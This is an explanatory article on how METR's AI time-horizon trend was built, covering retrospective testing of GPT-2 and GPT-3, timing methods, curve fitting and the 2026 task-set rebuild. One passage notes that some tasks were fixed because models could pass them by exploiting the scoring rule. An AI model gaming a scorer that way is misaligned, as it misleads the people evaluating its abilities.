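# Testing old AI models on new benchmarks to build long trend lines

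## Why old models are tested again, and how a time horizon is calculated

Retrospective scoring means running an older AI model on tasks written after its release. Some of the best-known charts of AI progress depend on it. They begin with GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to continue text) that OpenAI released in 2019, and run up to recent systems that write and debug whole programs. Researchers gave GPT-2 the tests used in these charts years after its release, because tests from 2019 no longer distinguish between today's best models, and most tests written for those models are far too hard for GPT-2.

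A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its scores have a floor and a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, points out that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score 0%, or a good model from an extremely good one if both score 100%, so it can only compare models that score in between. (On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from blind guessing.) *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score near 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning about pronouns.

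Models move quickly through the middle of a benchmark's score range. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with more saturation among older ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference. The paper counts a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling, defined as the best score so far. A saturated benchmark may therefore still contain many unsolved tasks. These hardly matter for a trend line, because the test no longer measures progress once the leading models tie.

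### Three ways to build a long series

The easiest way to build a trend line is to collect the scores that developers published at the time. This needs a benchmark that people kept using and that no model has yet maxed out, so such series tend to be short. Hindsight has little effect on these scores, because the tasks already existed when the later models came out, and nobody testing a 2020 model back then could use prompting tricks from 2025. It can still affect which surviving benchmark someone chooses to plot today.

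A longer series is possible if benchmarks have models in common. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and models B and C both took a hard one. A and C can then be compared through B, even though they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues used this idea in a statistical method that gives every model a capability number and every benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. They used existing scores and, to ensure enough overlap, dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, many of them from outside sources that ran different models in different ways. Because the method estimates all the capability and difficulty numbers together, a score published in 2025 can change the estimated difficulty of an old benchmark, and with it the estimated capability of a model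 from 2020. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a continuously updated version of this method.

Retrospective scoring is the third method, and it takes the most work. Someone must still be able to run the old models or find an acceptable substitute. The tasks must include some that the weakest model passes and some that the strongest fails, with a common measure of difficulty across the whole range. The advantage is that one team can test every model on the same tasks with the same scoring rule. But that team already knows how the models progressed. A team writing easy tasks in 2024 has a fair idea of what GPT-2 could do, and it knows prompting techniques that nobody had in 2019.

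### Human time and the 50% time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, built the most influential series of this kind. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses about 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a trading tool run 30 times faster.

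The human times come from baseliners, people whom METR paid or assigned to do timed tasks. For the longer tasks, these were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average and were offered a bonus for finishing fast. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. For the 21 tasks without a baseline, researchers estimated the time.

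These task lengths are rough. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of the times from single attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Excluding failed attempts also makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because baseliners often failed them.

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon does not measure how long the model itself works. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates with new measurements, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks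 of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get from pass and fail results to a horizon, METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), which is one half.

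For example, a model with h = 4 minutes and β = 0.6 has a 50% chance of success on a 4-minute task. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling of task length. A 1-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. At 8 minutes, one doubling past the horizon, the chance is σ(−0.6), or about 35%, and at an hour it is still about 9%. The chance is 80% at roughly 48 seconds, so this model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. That ratio is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

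Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR estimates h and β by searching for the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the estimate.

Floor and ceiling effects can also stop the search from settling on a value of h. If a model fails every task, a smaller h always fits better, and if it passes every task, a larger h always does. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored zero on all of METR's tasks of a minute or more, so METR could not have calculated its horizon from those tasks alone. At the upper end, METR added a notice to its page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

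The formula is a variant of item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In the ordinary version, a question counts as hard because strong test-takers get it wrong, and the scale has no natural units. METR instead sets difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of human time, and estimates only the model's ability. Horizons are therefore in minutes. A new model's results cannot change GPT-2's horizon, because METR fits each model separately. The method relies on a strong assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

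Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *BRIDGE*. They used an ordinary item response model to estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results alone, then compared the estimates with the logarithm of human time. The R² was 0.81, meaning that a straight line accounts for about four fifths of the variation. But the tasks run from seconds to many hours, and over so wide a range a good overall fit can still include large misses on single tasks. METR still calls human time a very imperfect proxy. Liu and colleagues also found a doubling about every six months, close to METR's figure, but they used METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes, so this is only partly an independent check.

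### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a straight line means exponential growth. If the line rises by b doublings a day, the doubling time is 1/b days.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long, or about 11.7 doublings. GPT-2 was released in February 2019 and o3 in April 2025, some 74 months later, which makes one doubling every 6.3 months, or about 193 days. The fit through all the frontier models of those years gives a slightly longer doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), because o3 lies above the fitted line.

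Using a straight line for the trend is a modeling choice. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's newer data and shows that four curve shapes fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

METR went back to the old models because it wanted a more stable slope. Its exploratory work covered only models from 2023 and 2024, on tasks of a minute or more. The horizon seemed to double about every six months over the whole period but about every three months within 2024, and only two of the models dated from 2023. That was not enough to extrapolate from with confidence, so METR wrote a set of much shorter tasks, some of which GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pass, and extended the trend line back to 2019.

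### A wrong level and a wrong slope

An error in the horizons can shift the whole trend line or change its slope. METR's human times could plausibly all be too long. When Kwa and colleagues had baseliners repeat a few fixes to METR's own code, the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well. Correcting the error would move the whole line down on a logarithmic chart but leave its slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged.

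An error in the slope affects forecasts far more than an error in the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by one doubling, or 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

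If the error in time horizons differs between old and new models, the slope of the trend line will be wrong, and this can go unnoticed. Kwa and colleagues repeated their calculation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs for which annotators had guessed how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR timed two of the long tasks, and the guesses held up. But METR had taken the guesses for the easiest group to mean about 4 minutes, and four of those fixes took baseliners 33 minutes on average. Easy tasks matter most for the horizons of weak models. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, got a horizon of under a minute on SWE-bench Verified, against 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while the stronger o1 came out slightly higher than on METR's tasks. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, against 143 days on METR's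 tasks for 2024 models. Six timed tasks are thin evidence that the guesses caused this difference, but it is clear how underestimating the time for easy tasks would make the trend steeper.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend line more than any single model's time horizon. They argue that models share errors, since a batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. This is a good argument for models that face the same tasks, but it is much weaker across the full six years. Kwa and colleagues report a score for GPT-2 only on the shortest tasks and for o3 only on the longer ones, so a flaw in the short tasks would move the old end of the line but not the new end.

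In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon is 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, because the slope comes out much the same. In the two-point calculation above, those values give doubling times of about 165 and 203 days. The models in between reduce this difference in the real fit, so the claim is fair for GPT-2 alone, given how wide the confidence interval already is. METR's argument does not cover errors in the same direction across several early models.

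Hindsight could produce an error of that kind. In its January note, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years, and allows that this could bias the selection. By contrast, METR wrote the short tasks so that models already several years old could be measured at all. If choices like these raise or lower every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time does not change. It is an open question whether they affect old and new models differently, which could change the slope of the trend line.

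## METR's short software tasks for GPT-2 and GPT-3

METR's first trend line used only long tasks. Most came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The rest came from RE-Bench, seven open-ended research problems in machine learning that METR counts as taking eight hours each. METR ran nine models from 2023 and 2024 on these tasks, and the error bars on the trend were very wide.

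A longer time span helps for a simple statistical reason. When someone fits a straight line to n points, the uncertainty in its slope is roughly

SE(b) ≈ s / (√n × d)

where s is the typical scatter of the points around the line and d is the standard deviation of the release dates. Testing more models from the same two years increases only n, so the uncertainty shrinks slowly. Adding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 roughly triples d, which cuts the uncertainty to about a third even before counting the extra points. In return, the oldest models get the most pull on the slope. The gain is also real only if the horizon grew along one straight line the whole time, and if human time puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale.

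The old models needed much easier tasks, because GPT-3 failed everything in HCAST and RE-Bench. Easy benchmarks already existed, such as LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Kwa and colleagues did not use them because they test skills that don't apply directly to software engineering. Instead, METR wrote a new set of tasks called SWAA (software atomic actions). In its January note, METR concedes that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K.

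### What SWAA contains and how METR wrote it

SWAA has 66 tasks, each a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds. They fall into five families, three of them multiple choice. In these three, the model picks a file with some property, decides which team at a company should look into an alert, or chooses the right action in response to a request. In one file question, the model has to pick which of credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe is most likely to contain a password. The fourth family is code completion, where the model fills in a single missing word. The fifth is simple arithmetic, sometimes posed as a word problem about software.

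Programmers make small decisions like these all day, and the longer tasks are full of them. But a SWAA task needs only one short answer, while an HCAST task usually involves running commands, reading the output and recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues say tasks under a minute measure knowledge that a software engineer needs, without requiring agency. The chart therefore compares GPT-2's ability to answer short questions with o3's ability to finish pieces of work.

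The five SWAA families are also a narrow sample. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. If the SWAA families were equal in size, each would have about 13 tasks, and one SWAA task would count for about 0.28. HCAST's 97 tasks come from 46 families, or about two per family, so a typical HCAST task would count for about 0.69. The weighting does little to correct the narrow sample for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because every task they passed comes from the same five families.

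METR already had its exploratory trend when it wrote these tasks, so it had to avoid choosing tasks that would put GPT-2 where the trend predicted. It wrote a first batch of 71 tasks without running any model on them. It then used only human results to decide which tasks to keep, dropping the five that more than one baseliner had failed. It also developed the few-shot prompt, a few solved examples that show the model the expected format, on a separate set of tasks.

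These rules block the most obvious kind of tuning, in which someone sees GPT-2 fail and swaps in easier questions until its score looks right. But what the authors already knew about the old models could still influence their choice of tasks. METR concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds in order to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Thomas Kwa, who led the development of SWAA, later said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had written many of the tasks. The paper credits Amy Deng, one of its authors, with creating most of them, and both statements can be true if she used Claude to draft them. Claude's involvement doesn't break METR's rule, which was about testing models on the tasks, but it means that a language model shaped many of the questions used to test language models.

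It's hard to say how much that matters. Text from language models tends to be regular, and a question is easier for a language model when the correct answer is also the most predictable continuation. If Claude's questions are like that, they would raise the scores of older models but barely change those of later ones, which are already close to 100% on SWAA. Progress would then look slower than it was. Comparing scores on the Claude-written tasks with scores on the others would test this conjecture.

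Contamination, meaning test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, is a smaller worry. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), only one of the 66 SWAA tasks is public. GPT-2 also came out years before the tasks were written.

### Two ways of timing people

METR's usual timing setup adds a few seconds to tens of seconds to every attempt. That hardly matters on a two-hour task, but it would make the timing of a two-second task meaningless. For SWAA, METR therefore built a custom web app and timed its own employees instead of contractors. The clock started after the person had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer, so it measured only the time spent reading and answering the question.

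People could answer each multiple-choice question only once, which discouraged random guessing. They could keep trying each fill-in question until they answered correctly or skipped it. METR timed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three times.

On HCAST, outside contractors did the tasks in the same environment as the AI models, and their measured times included much more than the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task that METR lists at ten minutes might therefore involve only two and a half minutes of actual work.

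Task times include this overhead on HCAST but not on SWAA, which exaggerates the difference in task length between the two sets. Models with horizons of several minutes therefore look further ahead of GPT-2 and GPT-3 than they would if both sets were timed the same way, and the rise from 2019 to 2023 looks too steep.

The effect on the whole trend depends on which timing rule METR would apply to all tasks. If METR had timed SWAA with its usual setup, and this had added ten seconds to every task, GPT-2's horizon would be about 12 seconds instead of 2. The doubling time calculated from GPT-2 and o3 alone would then be 248 days instead of 193. Ten seconds is an assumption, but it is within the range METR gives for the setup's overhead.

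METR could instead subtract the overhead from HCAST task times. This would shorten the short tasks by a larger proportion, because instructions take up a larger share of their time. GPT-4's horizon would fall a good deal, and o3's much less. The trend would then be flatter before 2023 and steeper afterwards, so the mixed timing rules may obscure some acceleration.

METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes long tasks look too short and biases the slope in the opposite direction. This has little effect on SWAA, where 236 of 249 human attempts succeeded, but on the two longer sets only 286 of 558 did. Kwa and colleagues say they may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress. Nobody has measured the timing overhead across the whole range of tasks, so it isn't clear which of the two errors is larger.

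In its March analysis of noise in human times, METR treated the SWAA times as exact because it had collected them differently and they had almost no effect on the horizons of recent models, which it was studying. But GPT-2's horizon depends entirely on the SWAA times.

### Which tasks measure which models

The table gives average success rates from Kwa and colleagues, where 1.00 means a model succeeded on every attempt. The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from later stand-in models, which METR used because the originals were no longer available.

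| Model | Released | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.40 | not run | not run |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| o1 | 2024 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| o3 | 2025 | none given | 0.65 | 0.40 |

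SWAA clearly separates GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but every later model with a SWAA score gets at least 0.97. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 score at the bottom of the scale on HCAST, which starts to distinguish between models only with GPT-4. The early points on the chart therefore depend on SWAA, and the later ones almost entirely on HCAST and RE-Bench.

No model scores in the middle of the range on both SWAA and HCAST. GPT-3.5 comes closest, with 95% on SWAA and 1% on HCAST. Ho and colleagues' statistical method connects separate benchmarks through the models they have in common, but here those models provide almost no information. The AI results therefore can't show whether METR has placed a 20-second SWAA task at the right distance from a 20-minute HCAST task. Only the time humans take on the tasks connects the two ends of the trend line, and METR measured that time under two different rules.

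GPT-3.5's horizon is also hard to measure because METR has no tasks near that length. Wikipedia's table of METR's original estimates gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5. The longest SWAA task takes 30 seconds, the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 passes nearly every task below this gap and fails nearly every task above it, so METR uses an assumed S-shaped curve to estimate where its success rate would cross 50%. A curve of a different shape could put that crossing somewhere else in the gap. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap limits their ability to measure horizons in this range.

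The curve also fits poorly around the gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes a jump in success rates at one minute, the boundary between SWAA and HCAST. One likely reason is that the tasks change in kind there. METR ran SWAA with a simple prompt, but on HCAST it used a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it run commands and work in steps. The scaffold requires commands in an exact format, which GPT-3 often couldn't produce, even right after a reminder. Some of its failures on HCAST may therefore reflect trouble with the tools as well as the difficulty of the task. A set of one-minute tasks that need only a written answer would help separate the two, but METR's paper has no such set.

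GPT-2 can take in too little text at once to work with METR's scaffold, so METR did not run it on the longer tasks and assigned it a score of zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues defend these imputed zeros by pointing out that GPT-3, a far more capable model, actually scored zero on these tasks. They also report that leaving the imputed zeros out has a negligible effect on the results.

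Both points are convincing. If a model has a horizon of 2 seconds and β = 0.6, the fitted curve predicts only about a 1.6% chance of success on a 4-minute task, so adding a failure on that task gives METR very little information. The imputed zeros may be the least serious of the problems with GPT-2's score.

Easy tasks can still affect the horizons of strong models, although they can't separate those models from one another. METR fits the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so failures that the curve rates as very unlikely have a large effect on the fit. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the model fails, that failure contributes ln(0.001), or about −6.9, to the log-likelihood that METR maximises. A failure on a task with a 50% chance of success contributes only about −0.7. A few careless errors on easy tasks can therefore make the best-fitting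 curve shallower, which can push its 50% point towards longer tasks.

METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Those tasks include short HCAST tasks as well as SWAA, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SWAA, but it does show that near-perfect scores on easy tasks can distort the horizon estimate.

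### Correct answers by guessing

METR's formula gives a model almost no chance on tasks far beyond its ability, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. Item response theory has a standard remedy, which adds a guessing rate g to the curve:

p = g + (1 − g) × σ(β(log h − log t))

With g = 0.25, the chance of success never falls below 25%, however hard the question is. METR sets g to zero for every task. Kwa and colleagues say this is effectively right for most tasks, affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and does not meaningfully change the paper's results.

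Correcting for guesses could still lower GPT-2's own score a lot. Suppose that every SWAA task were multiple choice, and that a model either can solve a task or guesses at random with a 25% chance of being right. GPT-2's success rate of 0.40 would mean that it could solve only 20% of the tasks, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40. GPT-3's rate of 0.65 would mean that it could solve about 53%. The correction would therefore halve GPT-2's score but take less than a fifth off GPT-3's. The real correction is smaller, because two of the five task families are not multiple choice.

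If β is again 0.6, halving GPT-2's success rate lowers its horizon by about 1.6 doublings, from 2 seconds to roughly 0.6 seconds. This estimate is rough because METR would also have to refit β. METR thinks GPT-2's exact horizon makes little difference to the slope between 0.5 and 3 seconds, and the estimate is within that range.

Ignoring guesses overstates GPT-2's ability and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3's, so the trend line starts too high and rises too slowly. Correcting for guesses would shorten the doubling time, but timing SWAA the same way as HCAST would lengthen it.

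### The trend from 2019 to 2025, and a check without SWAA

SWAA let METR fit a single line from GPT-2 to o3, which gives a doubling time of 207 days. Kwa and colleagues calculate its confidence interval, 166 to 240 days, by resampling their data 10,000 times, drawing first task families, then tasks within them, and then individual attempts. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR wrote, but not for an error that all the SWAA tasks share, such as one caused by a different timing rule, because every resample contains the same error.

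The straight line also fits well, with an R² of at least 0.96, but this is only weak evidence that the growth rate was constant. When horizons range from seconds to almost two hours, a steady rise will produce a high R² even if the growth rate changes somewhat.

METR's estimate of the doubling time has stayed similar as it added data. The earlier version of the paper estimated 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249. Its data ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later estimated about 196 days with both its original and its rebuilt task sets.

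Kwa and colleagues tested whether the long trend depended on SWAA by fitting another line using only HCAST and RE-Bench results from models from 2023 onwards. If that line, extended backwards, came close to the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3, it would suggest that SWAA's scores for the old models were roughly right.

In the earlier version, the doubling time was 191 days without SWAA and 212 days for the full series. The team wrote that these figures closely matched and that the recent trend "retrodicts the longer-term trend well", meaning that it predicts the past well. In the third version, the doubling times were 172 and 207 days, and the team wrote that the recent trend "may be faster than the longer-term trend", but that the difference was still within the margin of error.

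The addition of o3 probably explains much of the change. The third version added o3 to both lines, and its horizon was well above the trend. A single high point at the end tilts a two-year line much more than a six-year line.

Agreement within the margin of error is weak evidence when the margin is this wide. In its January note, METR itself calls the error bars without SWAA "super wide", so they would be compatible with quite different trends before 2023. The two lines also share their recent models, which makes their slopes more similar regardless of what SWAA contributes.

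Extended backwards, the faster line gives GPT-2 and GPT-3 shorter horizons than METR's figures. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about 8.6 minutes, and GPT-2 came out 1,726 days earlier. At one doubling every 172 days, that is about ten doublings, which puts GPT-2 at roughly half a second, compared with METR's 2 seconds. The same calculation gives GPT-3 a little over 3 seconds, compared with METR's 9. It gives GPT-3.5 about 46 seconds, not far from METR's 36, although METR had no tasks in that range to check it.

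Progress may really have been slower before 2023. Alternatively, SWAA may have overestimated the two oldest models' abilities, through lucky guesses or questions that suit language models. The check can't distinguish between these explanations, because METR removed SWAA and the old models together, and no other task set in the paper can measure those models.

The apparent acceleration after 2023 mostly disappears if SWAA overstates GPT-2's horizon by a factor of four and GPT-3's by a factor of three. Kwa has argued that these models' horizons are unlikely to be as much as ten times different on another benchmark. That seems reasonable, given how little either model could do, but the two lines differ by less than a factor of ten.

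## How the older models' scores moved when METR rebuilt its tests

In January 2026 METR replaced the task set behind its trend line with a larger one, called Time Horizon 1.1, and switched to different software for running models on the tasks. It then retested some of the same models. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is fixed, so any difference between its old and new time horizons must come from the measurement.

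METR's task set grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and edited another 53, changing the task itself, the time assigned for a human to complete it, or both. Most of the edits and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring rule. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has timed people on only five of these and uses estimates for the rest.

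SWAA, the set of one-step tasks that METR wrote for GPT-2 and GPT-3, still has 66 tasks. If none of the 53 edits were to SWAA, only 36 of the 162 longer tasks are unchanged. GPT-4 and later models pass nearly every SWAA task, so the tasks that distinguish these models changed much more than the test as a whole.

### GPT-4 fell and the newer models rose

The table compares METR's estimates from the old and the new setup, as METR published them in January.

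| Model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
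| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both versions of GPT-4 went down, and every model from 2025 went up. On the old tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than half again as long as the March version's. On the new tasks that improvement has all but vanished. (The 2 hours 17 minutes that METR's tracker page gives for GPT-5 in an example matches the old value.)

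A trend line gets steeper when its early points fall and its late points rise. With the rebuilt tests, METR's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for models since 2024. The 165-day and 131-day estimates use mostly the same models.

Comparing the first GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, shows how much of this change came from the older model's score. METR's old estimates put their time horizons 5.7 doublings apart, or one doubling every 172 days, and its new estimates put them 6.5 doublings apart, or one every 151 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update on the forum LessWrong, says the most relevant news is that METR's estimates of AI progress have become a lot faster. That is a fair description of the estimates, but about four fifths of the increase in doublings between these two models came from a lower score for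 GPT-4, which was nearly three years old.

METR says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. The November version of GPT-4 is an exception, since its new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR also acknowledges that its intervals describe how much the estimates could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the old and new sets share many tasks. This overlap makes a given change more surprising than it would be between two unrelated sets.

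### How much came from the tasks and how much from the software

METR's old software, Vivaria, was its own. The new one, Inspect, is an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. It ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software, with these horizons in minutes:

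| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. The new tasks raised o3's horizon with either the old or the new software, which strongly supports METR's account. That account is less convincing for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models from before 2025. Changing only the tasks or only the software cut its horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6, so neither change clearly accounts for more of the fall. Changing both cut it to about 5.

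METR also ran a statistical test comparing five models' scores on the old tasks under the two programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, which METR takes as reasonable evidence that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and prompts. The differences were spread across tasks, and only three tasks showed a significant gap on their own.

METR ran the first GPT-4 on the new tasks with its older software, Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the new software can't explain that model's 35% fall. METR did no such run for the November version, so its larger fall could include a software effect like GPT-4o's.

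The same changes lowered weak models' scores and raised strong models' scores. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. Scores would shift in opposite directions if the new tasks of a few minutes were harder for AI than their length suggests, while those of a few hours were easier. METR considers the new set better overall, and fixing broken tasks surely helps, but METR also says the new set measures a slightly different quantity.

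### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old values

METR estimated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the other models were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, so METR kept their old horizons alongside the new ones.

The joined series has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old series. Much of this agreement follows from how METR made the series, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. The oldest models affect a long trend line the most, and the scores of these three could not change. The changes were in the middle and at the recent end of the series.

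Splitting the series at the first GPT-4 shows this. On the old tests, the horizon doubled about every 203 days between GPT-2, at 2 seconds, and GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. The rebuilt tests put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, which lengthens that doubling time to 222 days. They shorten the doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 from 172 days to 151. These changes mostly offset each other, so the average barely changed. METR notes that the joined series fits a straight line slightly less well.

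Kwa and colleagues also extended the recent trend backwards to check whether it meets GPT-2, and the new figures change the result. Starting from the first GPT-4's old horizon, a doubling time of 165 days puts GPT-2 at about 0.6 seconds, compared with METR's figure of 2 seconds. Starting from the new horizon, a doubling time of 131 days puts it at 0.08 seconds, 25 times shorter than METR's figure. The uncertainty is large, since the same calculation gives about a third of a second at 161 days, the slow end of METR's interval.

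Lucky guesses or easy questions in SWAA could plausibly explain a threefold gap, but a 25-fold gap is much harder to explain that way. Time Horizon 1.1 therefore strengthens the case that growth really was slower before 2023, provided that the rebuilt tasks measure GPT-4's ability fairly.

### The correction of March 2026

Two months later METR found an error in its calculation. METR meant to choose the horizon h and slope β that make each model's results most probable. Its code also subtracted a penalty of β² from 10 times the measure of fit to the data, so it favoured shallow curves. Statisticians use this technique, called regularization, to avoid fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull every slope towards zero.

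A curve that is too shallow overstates the time horizons of strong models and understates those of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so most of the evidence comes from tasks shorter than its 50% point, and flattening the curve moves that point towards longer tasks. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so flattening its curve moves the point towards shorter ones. According to METR, correcting this error lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

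A 20% cut changes the trend only slightly, because it is about a third of a doubling. If Claude Opus 4.5's score had fallen by the full 20% and the first GPT-4's had stayed the same, the doubling time between them would rise from 151 days to 159.

METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results for 20 models, from the first GPT-4 onwards. One gives all models the same slope. Another caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so that failing a trivial task counts for less. Several drop the S-shaped formula and use the average success rate among tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the tasks, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The horizons of most other models varied less.

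To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curves without it, and predicted the missing results. The version with one shared slope predicted them best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

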